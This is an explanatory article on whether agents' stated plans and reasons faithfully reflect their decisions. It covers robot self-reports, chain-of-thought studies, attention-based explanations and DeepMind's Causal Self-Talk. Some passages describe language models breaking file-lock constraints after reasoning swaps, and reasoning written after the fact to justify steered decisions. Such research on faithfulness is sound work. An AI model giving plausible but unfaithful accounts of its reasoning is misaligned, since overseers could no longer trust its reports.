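# Agents that state their plans and goals in words, and whether this makes their behaviour easier to diagnose

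## What a self-report is and how it can be tested

In machine learning, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions, such as moves in a game, motor commands for a robot, or edits to a file. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built agents that also output sentences about themselves. A self-report is a statement in which an agent describes its own beliefs, plan, goal, reasons or past actions. For example, a household robot might print "I am going to the left room because the key is there" as it sets off.

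Most of these agents run on neural networks, which turn camera images into motor commands through long lists of numbers that no engineer can read directly. If a robot keeps walking into the wrong room, an engineer who can read its stated plans and goals might find the fault sooner than one who has only the numbers. That depends on how the agent produces those statements. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, describes the risk that an explanation is fluent and persuasive but misses the factors that drive the decision.

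### A robot that learns to fetch a key

*BabyAI* (2018) is a research platform in which a simulated agent moves around a grid containing keys, doors, balls and boxes. At every step the agent receives a written instruction and sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. As a small example modelled on this platform, suppose the instruction is "fetch the key", and the agent stands in a corridor between a left room and a right room, with the key in one of them.

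At each step the robot receives an observation and takes an action, such as turning, stepping forward or picking something up. Its policy is the learned rule that chooses an action based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning the designers also define a reward, a number returned after each action, such as 1 when the robot picks up the key and 0 otherwise. Nobody shows the robot what to do. It starts by moving more or less at random, and over a great many attempts the training program adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more probable.

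In imitation learning, an agent learns from a record of an expert's behaviour. The BabyAI platform includes a bot that can solve every task, and a designer can record what the bot saw and did as pairs of observation and action. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning. The network predicts the expert's action, and training reduces the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions. A cloned agent performs worst in positions the expert never visited, because it has no demonstrations to copy there.

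Under either method the robot needs some form of memory. If it glanced into the left room, saw the key and then turned round, the key is no longer in view. The network therefore carries an internal state, the numbers that hold what the agent has observed and computed so far. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, write $x_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $m_t$ for the internal state and $\pi_t$ for the policy's output, which gives the probability of each action. Two learned functions connect them:

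$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t), \qquad \pi_t = h(m_t)$$

The reward depends only on keys and the cloning error only on movements, so a robot trained in either way will not state its plans or goals in words unless its designers add a way for it to do so.

### Three places to put the words

One option is a decoder, a further learned function $g$ that takes the internal state $m_t$ and produces a message $z_t$, such as "The key is in the left room." Designers can train it on the key's true position, which they know because they built the grid. The decoder's output goes to a screen, not to the policy, so the words cannot cause the action. If an engineer deletes the decoder from the finished robot, the robot moves exactly as before.

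Decoders for language models have become much more expressive. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn another model's activations (the numbers inside it at a given moment) into a text description, and a second to turn the description back into activations. The method needs no human-written explanations. The description still comes from a separate model reading the activations, so it is not a self-report.

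Designers can also feed the message back into the policy, so that the next internal state depends on it:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)$$

The words can now cause the action, because a path runs from the sentence to the motors, but the agent may not learn to use that path. The network computed "the key is in the left room" from an internal state that already held the key's position, so the sentence gives the policy no new information, and the policy can ignore it and still work. Roy and colleagues found that adding the connection alone raised the influence of the words only slightly above chance, so they devised a training method, Causal Self-Talk, to make the agent use the words.

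The third arrangement is the chain of thought, text that a language model writes before its answer or action. The model writes it word by word, and the text becomes part of the input from which the model produces the action. Here too the words can cause the action, and there is direct evidence that they sometimes do. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tidying a file system without ever touching a locked file. The experimenters built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one particular file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of 114 pairs. When the experimenters swapped in the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43. Qwen3.5-9B went from none to 41 of 104. The swap made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B in a harder variant,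 where the lock had changed since the model last saw its value.

Other evidence suggests that a model can make a decision before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this for the decision to call an external tool, such as a search function. A simple classifier reading the activations just before the first word predicted the eventual choice with a score above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then computed the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and activations that did not, and added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the difference was added or subtracted. An unrelated change of similar size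 to the activations flipped none.

The written reasoning often supported the flip. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it could not play music, but with the push it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

These findings are compatible. A key-fetching robot might favour the left room before it writes anything, write an argument for that room as a result, and then go left because the argument is in its input. If that argument were replaced with one for the right room, the robot would go right. The text causes the action but is poor evidence of where the decision came from. How much of the decision is made before the agent writes probably varies with the task. The request alone may settle whether to call a tool, whereas working out the state of a lock takes several steps.

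### Plausibility and two kinds of faithfulness

A self-report is plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it describes what drove the action. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the system's real reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the two and gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator learns what explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties its output to the decision it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case.

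The "real reasoning process" is hard to get hold of. Roy and colleagues offered two definitions that an experimenter can measure. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour agrees with the self-report when nobody interferes. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour follows the self-report when an experimenter changes it. For the robot in the corridor, and a room $r$, they come to

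$$P(\text{robot enters } r \mid \text{report names } r) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{robot enters } r \mid \text{experimenter makes the report name } r).$$

With two rooms and no connection between the agent's words and its movement, either figure would be about 50%, so a score of 55% is barely above chance.

Reinforcement learning could easily produce a robot that always turns left if the key was in the left room in nine out of ten training runs. Suppose its designers add a sentence generator trained on people's commentary on successful runs. The robot then sees the key in the right room, prints "I saw the key in the right room, so I am going there", and turns left. The sentence is plausible and its first half is true, but it has no correlational faithfulness on that run because the behaviour contradicts it. Training the generator on the true state of the world ensures only that it describes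 the key correctly, not that it describes the robot correctly.

A robot might go to the room where it last saw the key and have a decoder that names that room correctly every time. Its words and movements agree, so its correlational faithfulness is high. If an experimenter changes the message to "The key is in the right room" while the robot is heading for the left room, the robot still goes left. Its causal faithfulness must be at chance because the decoder's output has no effect on the robot's actions.

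A self-report may match an agent's behaviour only in the situations that were sampled. Suppose the key lay on a yellow mat in every training room, and the policy actually heads for yellow mats. "I am going to the key" fits every one of those runs. If someone moves the mat to another room and leaves the key behind, the robot goes to the mat but still prints the same sentence. An engineer would want a self-report to reveal this kind of fault.

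A robot whose policy uses its own messages can pass the harder test by turning right when "left" in its message is overwritten with "right". Passing shows that the message affects what the robot does next, but not how the message arose, which was also the difficulty with the tool calls. The message may also be incomplete. The same robot might refuse to cross blue tiles, and if it gets stuck in front of one, a statement about the key would not explain why, even if the statement is accurate and affects the robot's behaviour.

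Faithfulness of either kind comes in degrees, and a test of it must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of text descriptions of activations, makes this a condition of explanation and argues that a check that could never refute a description cannot support it. The self-report "I am looking for the best way forward" is consistent with any movement the robot could make, so a careless scorer would give it full marks.

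### Information that is present but unused

Even if a decoder can recover the key's position from the internal state with 99% accuracy, the robot may not act on that position. The always-left robot's network processes the camera image, so its internal state may well contain the key's position, but its policy doesn't use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of classifiers trained to read properties out of networks, calls this difference between what a network encodes and what it uses a main limitation of the method. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the difference can arise when information is left over from earlier processing and no later step uses it.

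*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear example from an image network that counts objects. The network was run on a picture with two objects and on the same picture with one removed, and activations were copied from one run into the other to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a classifier could read the total from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations did not change the count. In the middle layers, the classifier did much worse, but copying the activations of a single object changed the answer from one to two. So a classifier's failure is also weak evidence, since a network may depend on information that a simple classifier cannot read.

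The gap also appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a classifier that distinguishes truth from falsehood using the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split those activations into thousands of separate features. The features that mattered most to the classifier overlapped by only about 12% with those to which the model's own True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the classifier changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

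In the file-system experiment, when Mouseli and Moayedi switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files that the history plainly listed as locked and whose status had not changed since. The same model gave nearly perfect answers when asked directly about such files on saved histories. A correct answer to "Is this file locked?" therefore did not guarantee that the next command would respect the lock. The answer and the command also depended on different parts of the input.

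Intervening on an agent's internal state shows whether its policy uses the information encoded there. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes the procedure for agents trained by reinforcement. The experimenter finds the direction in the activations that encodes some fact, pushes the activations along it, and checks whether the chosen action changes as predicted. A random push of the same size serves as the comparison. With the key robot, the experimenter would shift the internal state from "left" to "right" and watch which way the robot turns. The test does not show that the decoder's sentence affects behaviour, because the experimenter changes only the internal state.

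### What "easier to diagnose" could mean

For an engineer, diagnosing a faulty behaviour means understanding its cause well enough to predict or repair the behaviour. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to measure this. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings of understanding or confidence record users' opinions but don't show whether the explanation serves its purpose. They propose testing users on tasks with right answers instead.

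The most direct test is to predict the agent's next action from its self-report. This is easy to score, but if the self-report is "I will turn left", the reader only has to copy it. A harder version changes the situation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward prediction, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output, from counterfactual prediction, in which the person has seen one case explained and must predict the output on an altered one. In the yellow mat example, "I am going to the key" supports excellent forward predictions in the training rooms but a wrong prediction as soon as the mat moves. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that even a faithful explanation can fail such tests, because it may contain enough for a machine to predict the output and still be of no use to a human reader.

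Naming the cause of a failure is a different task from predicting behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers suggest training several copies of an agent on different rewards and asking people to pick from a list the goal a given copy is pursuing. For the robot, the list might include "reach the key", "reach the yellow mat" and "always turn left". An engineer could predict dozens of turns correctly and still pick the wrong goal, because all three lead to the same turns whenever the key is on a mat in the left room.

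In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) prefer repair as the test, because they hold that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks. In their proposed benchmark, an engineer tries to fix a deliberately broken agent and is scored on how well it performs afterwards. Being able to repair a fault is different from being able to name its cause. An engineer may know that the robot follows mats but fail to retrain it properly, or may cure the fault by shuffling the furniture at random and retraining, without learning what the fault was.

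Each of these measures needs a comparison with someone who has the same material except the self-report. An engineer debugging the robot already has video of its runs, the training code and the reward log, and these may explain much of its behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this comparison by having people predict a model's behaviour first without its explanations and then with them. If engineers predict 80% of the robot's turns correctly from video alone and 83% with its sentences added, the sentences have contributed three percentage points. The difference can also be negative. An engineer who reads "I am going to the key" may spend the afternoon checking the key detector and miss the mat, which a colleague with only the video might notice.

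## Game-playing agents whose explanations were rated by people

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and their collaborators built two systems that described a game character's moves in everyday language, one for the arcade game Frogger and the other for text adventures. The researchers evaluated the descriptions mainly by asking people to rate them or choose between them.

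### Frogger: reasons learned from human players

In Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then jump between floating logs to cross a river. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out in *Rationalization* to explain a program's moves in the game "as if a human had performed the behavior". They treated the problem as translation. A network that can turn a French sentence into an English one might also turn a game position and a move into something a player would say. They acknowledged that such a sentence need not reflect how the program made its decision.

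The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a remark. They used these to write a grammar (a set of rules) that generates similar remarks for any position and move, then trained a network on its output. On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network's sentence matched the correct rule between 69% and 80% of the time. Always picking the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. These figures measure agreement with what players tend to say in a given position. They don't measure agreement with any program's reasons. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, describes this stage as an "existence proof" that a network could generate satisfying explanations.

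In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) stopped using the grammar and trained their model on people's own words. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and recorded them explaining the move aloud. Software transcribed each explanation, and the player could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 examples.

The network had two parts. An encoder read the position as a string of symbols, followed by the frog's location, its latest move and its remaining lives, and turned all this into a list of numbers. A decoder then wrote a sentence from those numbers, one word at a time. If $X$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the words, the network assigns the sentence the probability

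$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid X) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, X),$$

and training raises this probability for the sentences that players really said. A typical result was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

$X$ includes the move, so the network generates a reason to fit a move that has already been made. A program that always jumps left would get the same explanation for the same jump as one that predicted where the logs would be.

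To see what people made of the sentences, Ehsan and colleagues showed 128 people five short videos of the frog making a move. Beside each video were three explanations: the network's, a human one that three researchers had agreed was the best, and one drawn at random from the players' remarks. The raters marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each explanation

- made them confident in the character's ability,
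- looked as if a human had made it,
- adequately justified the action, and
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

People rated the network's explanations well above the random ones on all four measures and below the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues conceded that random remarks are a weak baseline, and that beating them shows only that the sentences are not nonsense.

### HEX-RL: facts chosen by the agent's own weights

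In a text adventure, the player reads descriptions and types commands. In *Zork*, for example, a player who finds a jewelled egg in a bird's nest can type "take egg". *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents HEX-RL, an agent that plays these games. Its explanations come from numbers that it uses to pick a command.

HEX-RL stores what it has read in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each have a subject, relation and object, such as "egg, in, forest". After each move, a language model answers questions about the new text, such as "What am I carrying?", and the answers become facts in the graph. The agent sorts current facts into four smaller graphs for the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as location.

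The agent combines these graphs using attention, a mechanism that gives each item in a list a weight and then adds the items up in proportion to their weights. In simplified notation, the agent computes

$$v_t = q_t + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \odot g_i$$

at step $t$, where $q_t$ summarises the game's text and the whole knowledge graph, $g_i$ represents one of the four smaller graphs, and $\alpha_i$ holds the attention weights for the entities in it. The policy chooses a command from $v_t$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights together with the rest of the network, to earn more points.

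To explain each step, a program puts facts about the entities with the largest weights into sentence templates. When the agent took the egg, the explanation was "egg is interactable". When it opened a bottle, the explanation was "I am in the Kitchen now. I have bottle. Bottle is interactable." The method fails when the reason for a move is not a kind of fact that the graph stores. When the agent tried to go west from a library's rare books room, the explanation was only that it was in that room.

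Facts about the current room also can't explain a move that pays off much later. A *Zork* player has to pick up a lamp early on, for no reward, because a later stretch of the game is dark. HEX-RL therefore builds a second kind of explanation after the game is over, from 300 saved games played by the trained agent. A first filter looks for steps that depend on each other. For a step $A$ and a later step $B$, it estimates

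$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{\text{number of games containing both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number of games containing } B}.$$

If the agent took the egg in every game in which it opened the egg, this probability is 1, and "open egg" becomes a reason for "take egg". A second filter uses a language model trained on transcripts of human games and keeps the later steps that this model would have predicted. A third filter keeps steps that share an object or a location, earned points, or had a high estimated value. In one *Zork* game, the filters cut a five-move route from the kitchen to the egg down to two moves, climbing the tree and taking the egg.

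These whole-game explanations are less closely tied to the policy than the step-by-step ones. The first filter finds regularities in what the agent did, and these might come from the game's rules rather than from anything the agent computed. The second favours steps a human player would take, which makes HEX-RL more like the Frogger system.

Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL with four other agents on nine games. The table gives scores as a percentage of the available points, averaged over the games.

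| Agent | What it works from | Average at the end of training | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-A2C | Text only | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| KG-A2C | Graph built by extraction rules | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| SHA-KG | Graph built by rules, with hierarchical attention | 27.2% | 33.1% |
| Q*BERT | Graph built by answering questions | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| HEX-RL | Graph built by answering questions, with hierarchical attention | 28.2% | 35.8% |

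Q*BERT is the agent most similar to HEX-RL. It builds its graph in a similar way but lacks the four smaller graphs and the attention over them. HEX-RL's average score was slightly lower than Q*BERT's and its best score slightly higher, so the explanations reduced performance little, if at all. All five agents played poorly by human standards. HEX-RL averaged about 30 points out of 350 on *Zork*, so there were many failures to diagnose.

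Forty people, most of them unfamiliar with the games, then compared HEX-RL's step-by-step explanations with those of an alternative that used no knowledge graph and quoted the part of the game's text with the most attention. For the bottle, it quoted a line about a brown sack that smelled of hot peppers. Each person judged ten pairs, and the majority preferred HEX-RL's explanations for confidence, human-likeness and understandability. In another study, the whole-game explanations did about as well as the step-by-step ones on most questions, and significantly better on whether readers understood how the sequence of actions related to the goal. Thirty more people compared versions with different filters, and each added filter improved the ratings on at least two of three questions.

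### Do attention weights show what mattered?

The attention weights used to produce HEX-RL's explanations also help determine its commands, although the policy never receives the printed sentence as input. There is therefore more reason to think HEX-RL's explanations are faithful than to think the Frogger system's are. Peng and colleagues describe the facts with the largest weights as those that "most influenced" the agent's choice, but a fact can have a large weight and still make little difference to that choice.

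Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on networks that classify text and answer questions about it. In one negative film review, the network put a lot of attention weight on the word "waste", which looks like a good explanation. They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same verdict. Across their datasets, they could often shuffle the weights at random with little effect on the output. The weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed. They agreed much more closely in simple networks that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arises in networks that mix information between words before applying attention, so that the weight on "waste" is a weight on a blend of the whole review.

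Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted items instead of rearranging the weights. Some of their networks applied attention first to words and then to sentences. In these networks, neither deleting the most heavily weighted sentence nor deleting a random one changed the decision in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. Part of the reason is that documents repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences. When only one of the two deletions changed the decision, it was usually the deletion of the top-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

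Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that the alternative attention weights were artificial. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. They trained whole networks to imitate the original verdicts with different weights. This was possible, but the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had.

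They then gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews from the site IMDb, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. So the original weights had picked out words that were informative about the verdict. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but a word can be informative about the right answer even if the original network didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful account in attention weights.

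Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the dispute moved researchers from looking at attention patterns to changing or removing parts of the network. In a recent experiment of this kind, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small language models' attention to punctuation and words such as "of" and "the" by 16% to 24%, and found no consistent improvement in the models' predictions. However, they had checked the increase only over short distances, and the benefit they failed to find was at longer ones.

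The same objection applies to HEX-RL. The term $q_t$ already contains the game's text and the whole knowledge graph, so the egg could influence the command through $q_t$ even if its attention weight were zero. The network that encodes each smaller graph also mixes information between connected facts, much like the text networks that gave Jain and Wallace the weakest results. However, the attention weights were part of the network throughout training, which is Wiegreffe and Pinter's main reason for taking such weights seriously.

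A direct test would be to set the egg's attention weight to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent still types "take egg". Setting a random fact's weight to zero instead would provide a comparison. Peng and colleagues reported no such test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does something similar with a network that predicts which laws apply to a court case, removing the most heavily weighted sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. Deleting the egg from the knowledge graph would not be a substitute. HEX-RL can only name objects in its graph, so it could not type "take egg" whatever its attention weights were.

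### What the ratings can establish

People rated the explanations as readable and suited to the scene. These ratings help a designer choose an explanation style for a product that people have to work with. In the 2017 Frogger study, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves and were more satisfied with the one that gave reasons than with the one that announced its moves or the one that displayed numbers.

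The ratings cannot show that the explanations were true of the agent. Human players made the moves in the 2019 study's videos, so the network could not have been describing a program's reasons. Raters still scored the sentences on how well they explained "why the agent behaved as it did".

A second part of that study shows how this could mislead an engineer. Ehsan and colleagues trained one version of their network on only the seven-by-seven block of cells around the frog, which is about as much as a reinforcement learning program needs to play well, and another on the whole board. Sixty-five people compared the two. For a robot that had just made a mistake, 46 preferred the whole-board version and 17 preferred the narrower one. Several said the extra detail would help them find the error. But if the robot's policy received only the nearby cells as input, a whole-board explanation could attribute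 the mistake to a distant log that wasn't in that input.

Raters may also have trouble judging each quality separately. In the HEX-RL study, scores for human-likeness and understandability had a correlation of 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. People may have understood the agent better when the explanation sounded human, or they may have based both scores on one general impression. In the Frogger study, the best human explanations got lower ratings when they appeared next to the whole-board network's sentences, so ratings depended partly on which other explanations were shown.

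*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) points out that the Frogger measures were mostly about perceived understanding. Explanations also don't always make a favourable impression. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that attention-based explanations were not effective at increasing people's trust and reliance.

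In the HEX-RL comparison, both explanations came from attention weights, so raters' preferences between them could not show whether attention was a good guide to the agent's choice. The raters saw a description of the room, a command and two explanations, and they would have seen the same things if the agent had chosen that command for a different reason.

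## An agent trained to listen to its own statements: Causal Self-Talk

Roy and colleagues at DeepMind built an agent that let them test something the Frogger and HEX-RL studies did not, whether changing an agent's explanation would change its next move. Their method, Causal Self-Talk, trains an agent to report where it believes an object is and to act on the report. They then overwrote the report with a false one and recorded where the agent went.

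### The DaxDucks task

The agent moves around a simulated 3D building that has a middle room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. It receives the view from where it stands and a line of text. In the centre of each outer room is a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". A trial has four steps:

1. The agent starts in the middle room, facing a random direction, with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai."
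2. It enters an outer room. If it points the centre of its view at the duck, the text gives the duck's tag, for example "This is a kleeg."
3. It either touches the duck or leaves to look elsewhere. Touching any duck ends the trial, but the agent earns a reward only if the tag matches the instruction.
4. The agent goes back to the middle room and gets a new random instruction. The ducks usually keep their tags, but 10% of the time the program shuffles them.

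An episode lasts 5,000 steps and contains as many trials as fit in that time. Trained agents earned about 200 points per episode. If each correct duck is worth one point, that is about one correct duck every 25 steps.

An agent without memory would have to search on every trial. If it tried the rooms in random order, it would enter 2.5 rooms on average to find the right duck. An agent that remembers seeing the gavagai in the blue room can go straight there, although its memory may be out of date. If a shuffle is equally likely to produce any arrangement, a tag seen in the blue room on one trial is still there on the next with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.925$. When the agent finds a kleeg where it expected a gavagai, it has to update its memory.

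The agent can't read any tags from the middle room, so its first choice of room depends on what it remembers. That choice shows where it expects the tag to be, and the program records where the tag really is. After a shuffle that the agent hasn't noticed, these two locations differ. Researchers can therefore compare a self-report with the truth and, separately, with the agent's behaviour.

### Why the agent can ignore its own message

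The agent's internal state $m_t$ is the memory of a recurrent network with 512 units, updated at every step. A decoder reads this state and assigns a probability to each possible message, and the program draws the message $z_t$ from those probabilities. Roy and colleagues tried two kinds of message. One gives a room label for each of the four tags. The other is a sentence about the instructed tag only, such as "The gavagai is in the blue room." They trained both on the true positions of the tags.

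An ordinary decoder's message never reaches the policy, so changing it cannot change the agent's actions. If an experimenter writes a randomly chosen outer room into the message, the agent goes to that room next about a quarter of the time, by chance.

If the designers feed the message back, the next internal state is $m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)$, where $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation. But the decoder produced the message from $m_t$ and a random draw. If $w$ is the true arrangement of the tags, then

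$$P(w \mid m_t, z_t) = P(w \mid m_t).$$

A policy that ignores the message can therefore earn as much reward as any policy that uses it, so reinforcement learning does not favour using it.

Because the message is drawn at random, an agent that follows it can do worse than one that ignores it and relies on its internal state. Suppose the evidence in the internal state supports a 70% chance that the gavagai is in the blue room and a 10% chance for each of the other three. An agent that always goes to the likeliest room finds the gavagai on the first try in 70% of trials. An agent that goes wherever the sampled message points does so in only $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 52\%$.

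### Erasing the memory so that the message matters

Roy and colleagues treat the message as communication between a speaker and a listener. In a fed-back decoder, both are the same internal state, so the listener already has everything the speaker could pass on. Their remedy is to give the listener an older memory. They take the message from step $t$ and combine it with the internal state from an earlier step $t'$:

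$$\tilde m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_{t'}), \qquad \tilde\pi_{t+1} = h(\tilde m_{t+1}), \qquad t' < t.$$

The tilde marks the state and policy that result from the swap. As before, $h$ turns an internal state into action probabilities. The older memory lacks what the agent observed between $t'$ and $t$, but the message can supply some of it.

Suppose the agent sees the gavagai in the blue room at step 40. At step 400 it is in the middle room with the instruction to collect a gavagai, and its message is "The gavagai is in the blue room." The program then replaces the agent's memory with the one from step 0, before it had seen any ducks. Based on that memory and the view of the middle room, there is a one in four chance that the gavagai is in the blue room. With the message, the chance is much higher, so an agent that uses the message finds the duck sooner than one that ignores it.

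In all their experiments, Roy and colleagues reset the memory to the start of the episode, so $t' = 0$. They point out that this amounts to applying dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, to the whole memory at once.

### Three ways to train the agent

Resetting the memory makes the message useful, but the designers still have to decide what the agent should do with it. Roy and colleagues tried three options.

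The first is to reward the agent for doing well after a reset. While the agent is playing, the program resets its memory with a probability of 3% at each step, or about 150 times per episode. The agent continues from there, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to increase the expected reward after the reset,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{\,k-1} r_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and $\gamma = 0.95$ makes later rewards count for less. This variant needs no additional loss, but it does need additional play, because the agent has to act with its memory erased.

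The second option, memory reconstruction, works on recordings of earlier play. At each recorded step, the program computes what the internal state would have been after a reset and penalises its squared distance from the real one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MR}} = \lVert \tilde m_{t+1} - m_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

To bring this loss to zero, the network would have to rebuild its entire memory, including any parts unrelated to ducks, from one message and one observation.

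The third option, policy distillation, also uses recordings but compares behaviour instead of memory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PD}} = \sum_{\Delta > 0} \gamma(\Delta)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{t+\Delta} \,\|\, \tilde\pi_{t+\Delta}\big).$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The loss is low if an agent with an erased memory, given only the message, acts as the original agent did. Roy and colleagues cut the recordings into blocks averaging about 33 steps and weighted all steps in a block equally.

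The reward and distillation variants can train the agent to behave differently. Suppose an agent that has just touched the wrong duck in the red room avoids that room for the next few trials, even when the right duck is there. Reward training would teach the reset agent to go straight to the red room, because that earns more reward. Distillation would penalise this, because the original agent would have stayed away. Distillation is therefore aimed more directly at a faithful report of what the agent does. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the reward variant may have benefited because, in DaxDucks, the message that earns the most reward is also the true one.

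### Injecting a false room

To measure correlational faithfulness (whether behaviour agrees with the report when nobody interferes), Roy and colleagues recorded how much probability the decoder gave, while the agent was in the middle room, to the room the agent entered next, whether or not the right duck was there. For the sentences, they computed the probability of each of the four possible sentences about the instructed tag and scaled these to add up to 1.

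To measure causal faithfulness (whether behaviour follows the report when an experimenter changes it), the researchers injected a message at the start of each trial that gave a random room as the location of the instructed tag, then recorded whether the agent went to that room next. They had trained the agents with resets to the start of the episode, so they also had to reset the memory when they injected the message.

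| Method | Causal faithfulness with labels | Causal faithfulness with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | Chance | Chance |
| Fed-back decoder | Slightly above chance | Below the reward variant |
| Causal Self-Talk, reward | Far above chance | Largest gain |
| Causal Self-Talk, memory reconstruction | Far above chance | No reliable gain |
| Causal Self-Talk, policy distillation | Far above chance | Moderate gain |

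The results for labels are averages over 5 to 10 training runs per method. With labels, the Causal Self-Talk agents had about the same correlational faithfulness as the two decoders, so someone who only watched the agents and read their messages would have had little reason to prefer one method to another. The differences appeared only when the researchers changed the message.

Memory reconstruction worked with labels but not with sentences. With sentences, it either disrupted the agent's learning of the task or failed to make the agent follow the message. Roy and colleagues suggest that this variant may also work poorly when the internal state is very large or varies in length.

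Sentences did worse than labels overall, perhaps because the labels cover all four tags. When the program resets the memory and supplies a sentence about the gavagai, the agent loses its information about the other three tags, so it has to search again if the next instruction is to collect a kleeg.

The sentences are also very simple. Each follows a fixed template, and once the instruction has named the tag, there are only four possible rooms to fill in. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to act on a message in the form of a sentence, but it is weak evidence about agents that write freely.

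### Steering the agent with true messages

Injected messages can also help the agent. To measure how much, Roy and colleagues first recorded the reward the agent earned without them when the program shuffled the tags before every trial, which made memories from earlier trials useless, and when it never shuffled them. They then shuffled the tags before every trial again, but injected a true message at the start of each one. The labels gave the positions of all four tags, and the sentence gave the position of the instructed tag. The more the agent used the message, the closer its reward should come to what it earned when the tags never moved. The reward variant again did best.

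The designers of Thought Cloning, a later agent that learns thoughts together with actions, also steered it by injecting thoughts.

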